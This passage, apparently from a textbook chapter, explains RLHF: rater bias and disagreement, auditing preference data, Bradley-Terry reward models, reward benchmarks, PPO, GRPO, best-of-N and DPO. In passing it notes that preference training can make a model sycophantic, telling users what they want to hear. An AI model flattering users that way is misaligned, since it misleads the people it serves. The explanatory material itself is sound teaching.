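
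### Raters' state while they work

A rater may judge the same answer differently when rested than after a morning of reading about abuse. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions could shift raters' choices in a consistent direction. They predict that strained raters will favour replies that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation over replies that move on to practical help.

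Their paper proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it, but has no new data. The evidence of psychological strain that they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge that there is little from people who compare chat models' answers. Their proposed pilot would look for the predicted style in the output of publicly available models. Even if it found that style, it could not show that raters' stress was the cause. That would require either a controlled experiment or records of what individual raters had read and how their choices changed, which developers keep private.

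The paper is more useful for explaining why averaging would not remove such a bias. Suppose that 20% of ratings come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the validating reply. The overall preference for that reply rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 points, however many ratings the developer collects. Shared working conditions also reduce the amount of independent information a large workforce provides. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 unconnected raters. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

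### When raters want different things

Some disagreement remains even when raters are careful, rested and consistent. Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM to record this disagreement. They recruited people born in 75 countries, collected details of their backgrounds and beliefs, and invited them to discuss personal values and controversial subjects with 21 models. They gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good answer.

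Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. They largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness mattered, with averages between 86 and 89. They were divided over whether a model should be aligned with their values, with an average of 54 and answers spread widely on both sides. This suggests that a developer can more safely pool ratings for accuracy and clear writing than for moral or political stance. However, the qualities participants said they valued correlated only weakly with those they credited when choosing an answer, so a survey cannot simply replace the ratings.

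Google's DICES dataset, released in 2023, applies a similar idea to safety. Raters in the United States and India judged whether a chatbot's replies in 990 conversations were safe, with 60 to 70 people judging each conversation. A second set has 350 conversations, each judged by more than 100 people in the United States. With so many judgements, researchers can compare how opinions are distributed in different groups. If 60% of raters call a reply unsafe, most people may find it borderline, or 80% of one group and 40% of another may consider it unsafe. Datasets usually store only the majority verdict, so researchers can't tell these cases apart.

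Few commercial datasets come from such a varied group of raters. InstructGPT's raters were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and the customers who supplied the prompts came mainly from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues said the model was aligned to this particular group, and did not claim that it was the right group to align to.

Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at Stanford found signs of such a skew in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They put nearly 1,500 questions from American opinion surveys to several language models and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Models trained only to predict text gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. The answers of OpenAI's models tuned on human feedback were closer to those of liberal, well-educated and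 wealthier people. One of these models gave Joe Biden, then president, an approval rating above 99%. The researchers noted that this shift matched what was known about OpenAI's raters, but they could not separate the raters' influence from that of the instructions and other training data. Those models are now obsolete, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

### What a single reward does to minority views

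The 99% figure illustrates how training can turn a majority opinion into a unanimous one. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer answer A to a moral question and 30% prefer answer B. A standard reward model would learn to score A higher than B by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. It would learn the same gap if every rater were torn and chose A 70% of the time, so the scores can't be used to tell whether raters disagree with each other or are each undecided.

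Reinforcement learning can then widen the majority's advantage. If training fully succeeds, it multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.85/β), where β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the trained model would reproduce the raters' 70/30 split with β = 1, but would give A about 4,800 times as often as B with β = 0.1. Real training stops short of this theoretical optimum but shifts the odds in the same direction.

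One remedy is a distributional reward, which predicts the range of scores that different people would give an answer. A developer could then see that an answer divides opinion and avoid it or have the model present both sides. This requires several ratings per answer, and the developer must still decide how to turn a range of opinions into one reply. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert points to the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 proof that no voting rule can combine individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few basic conditions of fairness. A distributional reward may also record non-attitudes, which are ratings given without a real opinion, as if they were diverse values.

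Personalisation adapts the model to each user, which avoids the need for a collective decision. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a single model on opposite responses to the same dilemma, such as a cautious choice and a risky one, and labelled each response with the preference it served. A small model trained in the ordinary way on one side of each conflict chose correctly 85% of the time for users on that side, but only 35% of the time for users on the other. Training on both sides raised these figures to 88% and 82%. The developer can then use examples from a person's history to steer the model towards their preferences.

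The people personalisation is meant to serve, those who disagree with the majority, may be the hardest to model. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained raters and asked language models to predict each person's choices from up to eight examples. This was up to 9.9 percentage points more accurate than a generic judge, and it worked best when the examples included the rater's spoken explanations. But predictions were worse for raters who often departed from the consensus. Personalisation also assumes that users have stable preferences, and it risks rewarding a model for telling them what they want to hear. It doesn't protect other people either, because, as Ouyang and colleagues warned, a model tailored to one group can still affect everyone else.

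Another proposal is to recruit a representative panel. PRISM includes samples of about 300 people each from Britain and the United States, matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. These samples were still somewhat skewed, and the recruitment platform didn't offer matched samples for any other country. PRISM as a whole has too many white, Western and educated participants, and all of them speak English. Large panels are also expensive. If 300 people had judged each of the 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data, OpenAI would have had to pay for 9.9 million rankings. Even with a perfectly representative panel, minorities are outvoted if the developer averages the judgements. Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving more weight to a minority group's preferences when a text affects that group disproportionately, but someone must then choose the weights. For questions of fact,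 the developer needs people who know the answer rather than a representative panel.

### Auditing a batch before training

A developer can check a batch of comparisons with modest effort. The procedure below adapts recommendations from Ghafouri and colleagues and adds checks for shared errors and differences between groups.

1. **Repeat some comparisons.** Show each rater 5 to 8% of their items again, at least 20 items later, with the two answers in the opposite order. For a batch of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. Fifteen to twenty repeats per rater will expose only the worst cases. If someone is consistent on 16 of 20 repeats, the margin of error is still about 18 percentage points either way.
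2. **Include items with known answers.** Have specialists settle some factual questions in advance, including some where a polished answer is wrong. Repeats cannot reveal an error that a rater makes every time.
3. **Vary the wording.** Write equivalent versions of 10 to 15% of the prompts, and ask a colleague to confirm that they really are equivalent. Large changes in the ratings suggest that raters are responding to the phrasing.
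4. **Give a random sample to several raters.** Calculate agreement separately for factual, stylistic and value-laden prompts. Where raters have agreed to provide background details, compare groups as well, and check whether choices drift during a shift or after distressing material.
5. **Find the cause before deleting anything.** Interview a few raters about how they understood the criteria. Rewrite instructions that people read differently, and exclude raters who fail easy repeats. Where people disagree consistently, keep their separate judgements and decide openly how to combine them.
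6. **Test the filter.** Train one reward model on the full batch and another on the filtered batch, then compare them on carefully checked judgements that neither has seen. If the filtered version does no better, restore the excluded ratings.

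## Training a reward model on the ratings

Once a developer trusts a batch of comparisons, they train a reward model on it. To build the model, they usually take a language model and replace the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, a score for the answer. Raters who compare answers don't give them scores, so the developer trains the model to produce scores that would explain the raters' choices.

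### From choices to scores

The standard method comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Their model gives every item a positive strength, and an item's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths. If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1, A wins 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, of the time. A reward model's score r can be negative, so the method takes exp(r) as the strength:

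P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_A) leaves a formula that contains only the difference between the scores, d = r_A − r_B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

The difference d is the logarithm of the odds that raters will choose A. When d is 0, the reward model predicts an even split. When d is 1, it predicts that raters will choose A 73.1% of the time, and this rises to 88.1% when d is 2 and 95.3% when d is 3. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve in different units. Bai and colleagues converted one point of reward into about 174 Elo points.

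Adding 100 to both answers' scores doesn't change the predicted probability that raters will prefer one to the other, so a score of 4 means nothing on its own. An answer that scores 4 also isn't necessarily better than one that scores 2 on a different prompt, because raters never compared the two. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI shifted all the scores from InstructGPT's reward model so that the raters' own example answers averaged 0.

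The model also assumes that one scale can explain every choice. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. But raters might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its warmth. No set of scores can reproduce all three preferences, so training would produce a compromise between them.

### What one comparison teaches the model

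Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice:

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) = log(1 + e^−d)

Here d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. If the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2, it predicts a 73.1% chance that the rater prefers A. The loss is 0.313 if the rater chose A and 1.313 if the rater chose B.

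Training then moves the two scores by equal amounts in opposite directions. The slope of the loss with respect to each score has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, so the scores move further when p is low. The table shows one training step with a step size of 0.1, treating the scores as if training could adjust them directly.

| | Rater chose A | Rater chose B |
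|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave this choice | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| Loss | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| A's score | 1.2 → 1.227 | 1.2 → 1.127 |
| B's score | 0.2 → 0.173 | 0.2 → 0.273 |
| New prediction that A wins | 74.2% | 70.1% |

If raters choose A 73.1% of the time, the many small steps towards A balance the fewer, larger steps towards B, and the gap between the scores stays at 1. The share of raters who choose B therefore determines how large the gap should be. If everyone chooses A, there are no steps towards B to balance the steps towards A, so the gap keeps growing until training stops.

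Training on rated answers changes the reward model's parameters, which also changes its scores for similar answers. This is how it learns to score answers that no rater has seen. It can also learn to reward features that merely correlate with raters' choices, such as length.

### Rankings, ties and strong preferences

Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, so a single pass through it could update the reward model on the same answer eight times. The model overfitted, meaning that it fitted its training data closely but predicted new comparisons worse.

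OpenAI solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. The model scores each of the nine answers once, instead of once for every pair it appears in, which also saves computing. Training then averages the loss over the 36 pairs before adjusting the model, so a nine-answer prompt doesn't count six times as much as a four-answer one, which has only 6 pairs.

The rater ranked the four Euro 2024 answers described earlier in the order C, A, D, B. If the model scores them 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5, its order matches the rater's and the average loss is 0.264. Training still raises C's score and lowers B's. The pairs with D and B push A's score up, but the pair with C pushes it down, so it rises only about half as much as C's.

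OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model for a single pass through the data, because further passes quickly made its predictions on new comparisons worse. This became common practice, but when Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models with different settings for *RewardBench 2*, eight of the 18 best had made two passes.

The basic loss requires a winner, so it cannot use ties, and OpenAI dropped them. Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equally strong. Discarding these comparisons is simple, but it removes the examples that could teach a model that two answers are equally good. A developer can instead keep a tie by counting it as half a win for each answer. The loss for that pair is then lowest when the two answers have equal scores.

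Developers can use the strength of a preference by adding a margin, m, to the loss:

loss = log(1 + e^−(d − m))

A strong preference gets a larger margin than a slight one. When the gap is 1, adding a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.693 and the push on each score from 0.269 to 0.5. Training therefore separates the scores of two answers more when one is clearly better than when it is only slightly better. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, credit this variation to Meta's team for Llama 2, a 2023 chat model. The drawback is that the scores are harder to interpret as probabilities, because a gap of 1 no longer corresponds to a 73.1% preference.

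### Scoring several traits

The simplest way to cover several traits is to train one model on all the comparisons to give one overall score. Anthropic did this with its separate helpfulness and harmlessness data. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one trait did much worse than chance on comparisons of the other, probably because a refusal is often the better answer in one dataset and the worse answer in the other. A model trained on both datasets learned to distinguish the two situations, and larger models depended less on the exact proportions of the data. But a single score doesn't show how the model weighs helpfulness against safety. The mix of data and the raters' habits determine that weighting without anyone stating it explicitly.

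A developer can instead train a model to output one score per attribute. ArmoRM, an open reward model from 2024, has 19 attributes, including helpfulness, coherence and instruction following. Its 569,000 training examples come from several public datasets, and each has scores for only some of the attributes. Training compares the model's scores with those available and ignores the rest. A second component, called a gate, then combines the attributes into one reward:

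R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₉r₁₉

The gate chooses the weights w according to the prompt. Suppose one answer scores 8 out of 10 for helpfulness and 3 for safety, while another scores 5 for helpfulness and 9 for safety. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, which might suit a cooking question, the first answer gets 7.0 and the second 5.8. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, which might suit a question about drug doses, the first gets 4.5 and the second 7.8. Separate attribute scores make this trade-off visible, but someone still has to set the weights or decide how the gate will learn them.

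Another option is to train a separate model for each trait, as Meta did for helpfulness and safety in Llama 2. Each model can specialise, and the developer can replace one without retraining the others. However, separate models take more computing, and their scores have different zero points and spreads, so the developer must put them on a common scale before adding them. An unsafe answer can also get a high total if it is very helpful. To prevent this, the developer can require a minimum safety score and rank only the answers that pass.

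Some newer systems combine different kinds of judgement. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) adds together a score against written criteria for the prompt, an overall score, and the results of programs that check explicit constraints. A program is much better suited than a learned score to checking, for example, whether an answer is under 200 words. Combining the three improved the results of both language models tried as judges.

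All these methods give each answer a single score, which hides disagreement between raters. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined a dataset in which several people had rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. For 43% of the answers, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. The team built a reward model that produces a spread of possible scores for each answer. It uses the technique behind many image generators, gradually turning random noise into a score. The developer repeats this 32 times to get both the average and the spread.

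The spread of scores helps to identify doubtful judgements. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, the model's accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1% when the researchers set aside the 30% of cases where its predictions were least certain. The spread is less reliable for identifying disagreement between people. The model's scores formed separate clusters for 63% of answers that had received both high and low ratings, but also for 38% of answers on which raters nearly agreed. The researchers still averaged the scores for reinforcement learning. The resulting policy scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, compared with 71.5 for a policy trained with ArmoRM.

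### Accuracy and calibration

Researchers usually test a reward model by measuring its accuracy on comparisons it was not trained on. *RewardBench*, a test from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), counts a win whenever the model scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. Random scores would win half the time. According to Lambert and Calandra, models trained on human preferences usually reach a maximum accuracy of 60 to 75%.

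InstructGPT's reward models fell within this range, matching 72.4% of the choices of familiar raters and 69.6% of those of held-out raters, as reported earlier. The raters agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. Under the same simple model of rater error as before, a perfect reward model would match a single rater about 84% of the time. On those assumptions, a model that matches 72.4% of choices picks the better answer about 83% of the time, roughly as often as a single rater does.

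Accuracy does not depend on how far apart the model scores the two answers in a pair. A model that separates every pair by 0.01 can have the same accuracy as one that separates them by 5, yet their rewards would have very different effects in training. Bai and colleagues therefore also checked calibration, or whether the predicted probabilities match how often raters make each choice. They grouped pairs by the gap between their scores and counted how often raters had chosen the higher-scoring answer. If the model is calibrated, raters should choose that answer in about 73% of pairs with a gap of 1 and 88% of pairs with a gap of 2.

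Anthropic's model trained only on helpfulness data followed the predicted curve very closely. The model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident: raters chose the higher-scoring answer more often than it predicted. With good calibration, a developer can use a rise in reward to estimate how much more often people will prefer the policy's answers. But the result holds only for answers like those in the training data. Accuracy fell when both answers had high scores, which was one reason Anthropic kept collecting fresh comparisons. Bai and colleagues attributed the fall to good answers being harder to tell apart, the data containing few of them, and two good answers tending to have similar scores.

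A reward model can also be well calibrated on average but badly wrong about a particular kind of answer. On a separate set of comparisons written by researchers, Anthropic's reward model chose the intended answer 86% of the time. In each of its three most confident mistakes, it rated a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance.

### Which features earn a reward

Accuracy does not show why a reward model scores one answer above another. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) investigated this using Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 comparisons and two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Both models were trained on three other datasets, but only one was also trained on Anthropic's, so comparing them gives an idea of the effect of Anthropic's data.

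The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, label the texts for 19 features. Two were the traits the data was meant to teach, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 included eloquence, positive sentiment and sexually explicit content. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's score when the others stayed the same. Harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points before the reward model was trained on Anthropic's data and raised it by 2.09 afterwards, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. Eloquence, which the data was not meant to teach, still raised the score after training, but by 0.81 points instead of 1.40.

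The trained model nevertheless gave the higher score to the answer that raters had rejected in 26% of all pairs in the dataset. The abstract of the paper seems to restrict this figure to pairs on which GPT-4 disagreed with the raters, but the calculation in the main text covers every pair. It breaks down as follows:

| Before training on Anthropic's data | After training | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
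| Agreed with the rater | Agreed | 48% |
| Disagreed | Agreed | 26% |
| Disagreed | Disagreed | 18% |
| Agreed | Disagreed | 8% |

The two rows that end in disagreement add up to the 26% in the paper's main result. The second row also shows 26%, but those are different pairs, which training corrected.

Some of the disagreements are probably the raters' mistakes, so the figure should not be read as the reward model's failure rate. An accuracy of 74% is normal for this kind of data, although here the model had already seen the pairs in training. GPT-4 saw no difference between the answers in 73% of all pairs, and the researchers often saw none either in the pairs they read. Where GPT-4 did see a difference, it agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both times, but on only 34% of those that the reward model got wrong both times. However, GPT-4 and the reward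 model are both language models and may agree because they share a bias, so their agreement does not prove that the raters were wrong.

Revel and colleagues also had another language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with raters fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tested, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new disagreement rose by 13% when the chosen answer became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected answer became more positive. These effects are modest and come from a reward model with 435 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The method is more useful than the numbers, since a developer can run the same analysis on any reward model before using it.

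### Reward-model benchmarks in 2026

Older public tests became too easy, so researchers have made harder ones. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, and most require the reward model to pick one good answer from four, which lowers the score for random guessing from 50% to 25%. The prompts cover factuality, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A sixth part uses prompts with several equally good answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a good reward model should score them all above any wrong answer without strongly favouring red over green. When Malik and colleagues introduced the test, models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

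RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can judge correctness regardless of style. Its hard section pairs a plain correct answer with a wrong one presented more elaborately. JudgeBench focuses on difficult questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives scores from Wang and colleagues (2026) and *Skill-RM* (2026).

| Reward model | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
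| ArmoRM, 8B | Scores 19 attributes | 66.5 | 67.7 | 53.2 |
| DRM-Multi, 8B | Produces a spread of scores | 65.6 | 68.8 | 58.6 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | One score | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| RRM, 32B | Reasons in writing, then judges | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| Auto-Rubric, 32B | Judges against written criteria | 82.3 | 88.1 | 80.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1, 8B | One score | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |

A small model that gives a single score can still match or beat much larger ones that reason at length, so neither size nor a more complex design guarantees a better result. Progress on style has been especially fast. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists an older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters at 42.1% on RM-Bench's hard section, which is worse than guessing. The best of the newer models with 8 billion parameters (8B) reaches 93.5% on that section and 96.0% on the whole benchmark, leaving little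 room for improvement. These tables mostly cover models that anyone can download, and the leading developers rarely publish such scores for the reward models they use in training.

A high RewardBench 2 score is a good reason to use a reward model for best-of-N, but a much weaker guide to choosing one for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose from 16 answers to the same prompt, and the quality of the chosen answers correlated strongly with the models' scores (0.87, where 1 is a perfect match). In their reinforcement learning experiments with 17 reward models, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring ones produced worse policies, because they had been built on a different model from the policy or trained on different kinds of prompts.

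Other studies support this caution. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that explain their verdicts. Their accuracy on three benchmarks had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the resulting policies. On one of those benchmarks, the models' accuracy varied only between about 73% and 76%, too narrow a range to reveal much of a relationship. A stricter measure that also considered whether the reasoning was sound had a correlation of 0.95 on the same benchmark. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

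## Training the chat model on the reward or on the ratings themselves

A developer can use a reward model for reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs only the raters' comparisons, not a reward model. With each method, the developer has to balance getting higher ratings against staying close to the starting model.

### One step of reinforcement learning

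Reinforcement learning repeats a short cycle many thousands of times. The example below uses invented numbers, a β of 0.5 and the earlier question about who won Euro 2024.

1. The policy writes an answer: "Spain won, on July 14 in Berlin."
2. The reward model scores the answer at 1.5.
3. The program subtracts the KL penalty. It divides the answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model, takes the logarithm and multiplies by β. If these probabilities are 30% and 15%, the penalty is 0.5 × log 2, or 0.35, which leaves a reward of 1.15.
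4. The program compares this reward with the one it expected, say 0.80. The answer did 0.35 better, so the update makes its tokens slightly more likely. If it had done worse than expected, the update would have made them less likely.

The expected reward comes from a separate network, the value model, which learns to predict how well the policy's answers will score. OpenAI started InstructGPT's value model as a copy of the reward model. PPO keeps each update small because the sampled answers come from the policy before the update, and they would poorly represent the answers of a policy that had changed a lot. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set margin, often 20%, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves PPO's training objective.

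A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), doesn't use the value model. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0, GRPO makes the first more likely and the last less likely, and doesn't adjust the middle two.

Training the chat model on the reward requires prompts but no new ratings, so a developer can extend it cheaply. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and had a language model write another 369,000. The chat model learned about as efficiently from the generated prompts as from those the raters wrote.

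### The objective and its ideal solution

Over many steps, this procedure tries to maximise:

average reward − β × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm from step 3. This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out as the starting point for DPO:

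new probability = starting probability × e^(reward/β) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of the multiplied probabilities over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The better one starts with a probability of 10%, and its reward is one point higher than the other's. With β = 0.5, multiplying its probability by e², or 7.39, gives 0.739. The other answer stays at 0.9, so the two add up to 1.639. Dividing 0.739 by that total gives the better answer a new probability of 45%.

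| β | Multiplier | New probability of the better answer | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 86% | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

With β = 0.5, the net result is highest when the policy is at 45%, where the average reward is 0.45 and the penalty is 0.20, a net of 0.25. At 86%, the average reward would be 0.86 but the penalty would be 0.79, a net of only 0.07.

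The formula can't raise the probability of an answer that starts at zero, so in theory training only redistributes probability among answers the model could already give. The formula also amplifies anything raters consistently favour, including agreement with their own opinions, which is one way a model can become sycophantic.

A developer cannot apply the formula directly, because computing Z would mean scoring every possible answer. Reinforcement learning approaches the solution by trial and error, and often stops well short of it. Bai and colleagues set β at 0.001. KL typically stayed below 100 in their runs, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points, and they thought it might be unnecessary. With β this small, the ideal policy would almost always give the top-scoring answer. The length of training probably limited the drift more than the penalty did.

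### Best-of-N and rejection sampling

Best-of-N uses the reward model without changing the policy. If an answer has a 10% chance of appearing in each sample and the reward model scores it highest, best-of-4 returns it 34% of the time and best-of-16 returns it 81% of the time. However, the model must write N answers for every one the user sees.

Researchers also call this rejection sampling, and often use the same name for a training method that uses it. The developer collects the winning answers to many prompts and fine-tunes the policy to imitate them. The policy then needs to write only one answer per prompt, and the developer can repeat the process with the improved policy.

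Choosing the best of N answers also shifts the distribution of what users see. The resulting drift has a simple formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Drift grows slowly, by at most about 0.7 each time N doubles, while the computation needed also doubles.

### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO starts from the ideal solution and rearranges it. If the policy's probabilities show which rewards it would be the ideal response to, a developer can read the rewards off the policy. Taking logarithms gives:

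reward = β × log(policy probability ÷ starting probability) + β × log Z

Z is impossible to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z disappears in the subtraction:

d = β × [log(policy ÷ start) for the chosen answer − log(policy ÷ start) for the rejected answer]

The loss is then the same as for a reward model:

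loss = log(1 + e^−d)

The policy therefore serves as its own reward model. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the policy to degenerate.

At the start of training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so d is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the chosen answer's probability and halves the rejected one's, then with β = 0.1, d rises only to 0.14, a predicted preference of 53.5%. To predict the 73.1% that corresponds to a one-point gap, the odds between the two answers must change by a factor of 22,026 (last row of the table), or about 10% per token when spread over a 100-token answer.

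DPO has two weaknesses that are not apparent from the derivation. One is that unanimous preferences keep pushing d up until training stops, as they do with a reward model, so β does little to restrain the policy. A comparison judged by only one rater always looks unanimous. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a variant called IPO, which sets a finite target for the gap, as a remedy for this overfitting.

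DPO's other weakness is that its loss depends only on the answers in the dataset, so training can lower the loss while moving probability onto other answers, including bad ones. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) therefore concludes that DPO and RLHF are not equivalent, because DPO's loss also permits solutions that RLHF would rule out. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new answers throughout training, and the reward model can give bad ones low scores.

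### Which method to choose

Best-of-N suits a developer who wants to test a reward model before training on it, or who has few enough users to generate several answers per request. DPO suits a team with a fixed set of comparisons and limited computing power. It needs no value model, reward model or new answers during training, and has fewer settings to tune. Reinforcement learning is harder to set up but can use any reward that scores a new answer, including the result of a program that checks code. Reinforcement learning for InstructGPT's largest model took about 12 times as much computing as the supervised stage, but less than 2% of what GPT-3's pretraining required.

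In Rafailov and colleagues' original experiments, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarisation and single-turn dialogue. A later survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), describes DPO as more stable but reports that carefully tuned PPO can outperform it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion.

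Much of PPO's advantage may come from training on fresh answers, which DPO can do too. In online DPO, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the current policy writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the program applies the DPO loss to the best and worst. This requires a reward model again, but still no value model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, and both clearly beat DPO trained on a fixed dataset. Training with answers that were refreshed only occasionally gave results close to those of fully online training. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also found that repeated rounds of DPO consistently beat a single round. A separate preference model judged newly generated answers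 more accurately than the one implicit in a DPO policy, which helps explain why it is useful to train on fresh answers scored by a reward model.

Fresh answers seem to matter most when users' requests differ from the training data. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then tested it on Reddit posts and news articles. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, rated Llama's summary above the reference summary.

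| Training on Reddit data | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| Followed by DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Followed by PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| Followed by GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

DPO was far ahead on the kind of text it had trained on, but had no advantage on news. PPO did worse on Reddit posts than supervised fine-tuning alone, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute partly to unstable training. The methods differed much less on a question-answering task. A developer who tests only on prompts like the training data could therefore overestimate DPO.

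Researchers have made many attempts to improve the DPO loss, with less benefit than one might expect. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared standard DPO with 19 alternatives on school mathematics problems. The best alternative scored 4.1 percentage points higher than DPO, but none was significantly better, and one, SimPO, was significantly worse. With five runs of each method and a strict threshold for significance, the experiment could easily have missed real differences.

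Li also found that the ranking changed with model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored highest, at 58.0%, while DPO scored 49.1% and SimPO 38.7%. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored higher than DPO, 85.8% to 83.9%, partly because its answers followed the required format more reliably. Li did not run GRPO at that size. The training data contained no human ratings, so these results are a better reason to test methods on the intended model than to prefer one method.

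### Training on corrections, critiques and thumbs

Developers can use raters' edits in two ways. If a rater corrects "Spain won, on July 13 in Munich" to "Spain won, on July 14 in Berlin", the developer can first of all fine-tune the policy to imitate the corrected answer, as with answers that raters wrote from scratch. This is simple and stable, but it trains the model on every word, including those that were already right, and never shows it what was wrong.

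The developer can also store the edit as a comparison, as Anthropic did, with the corrected answer as the winner. In DPO, the identical words before the first change cancel out of the loss, so the training signal starts at the change itself, such as a wrong date. Edits are therefore efficient comparisons if the editor improved the answer, which NVIDIA's editors did not always do.

A related method, DITTO, uses samples of a user's own writing instead of edits, and treats them as better than anything the model produces for the same task. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), it needs fewer than ten examples and improved win rates by an average of 19% over supervised fine-tuning and prompting with examples, on tasks such as emails and blog posts. Assuming that the user's version is better is reasonable for personal style but risky for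 facts, since a model may know more than the user.

Written critiques need another step because neither loss can use a comment directly. The developer gives a person or a model the prompt, answer and critique, and asks for a rewrite. After checking that the rewrite fixes the problem, the developer can use it as an imitation target or pair it with the original. Training leaves out the critique, so the policy learns to write the better answer without being told what to fix. If a model writes the critique as well, the process is a form of AI feedback.

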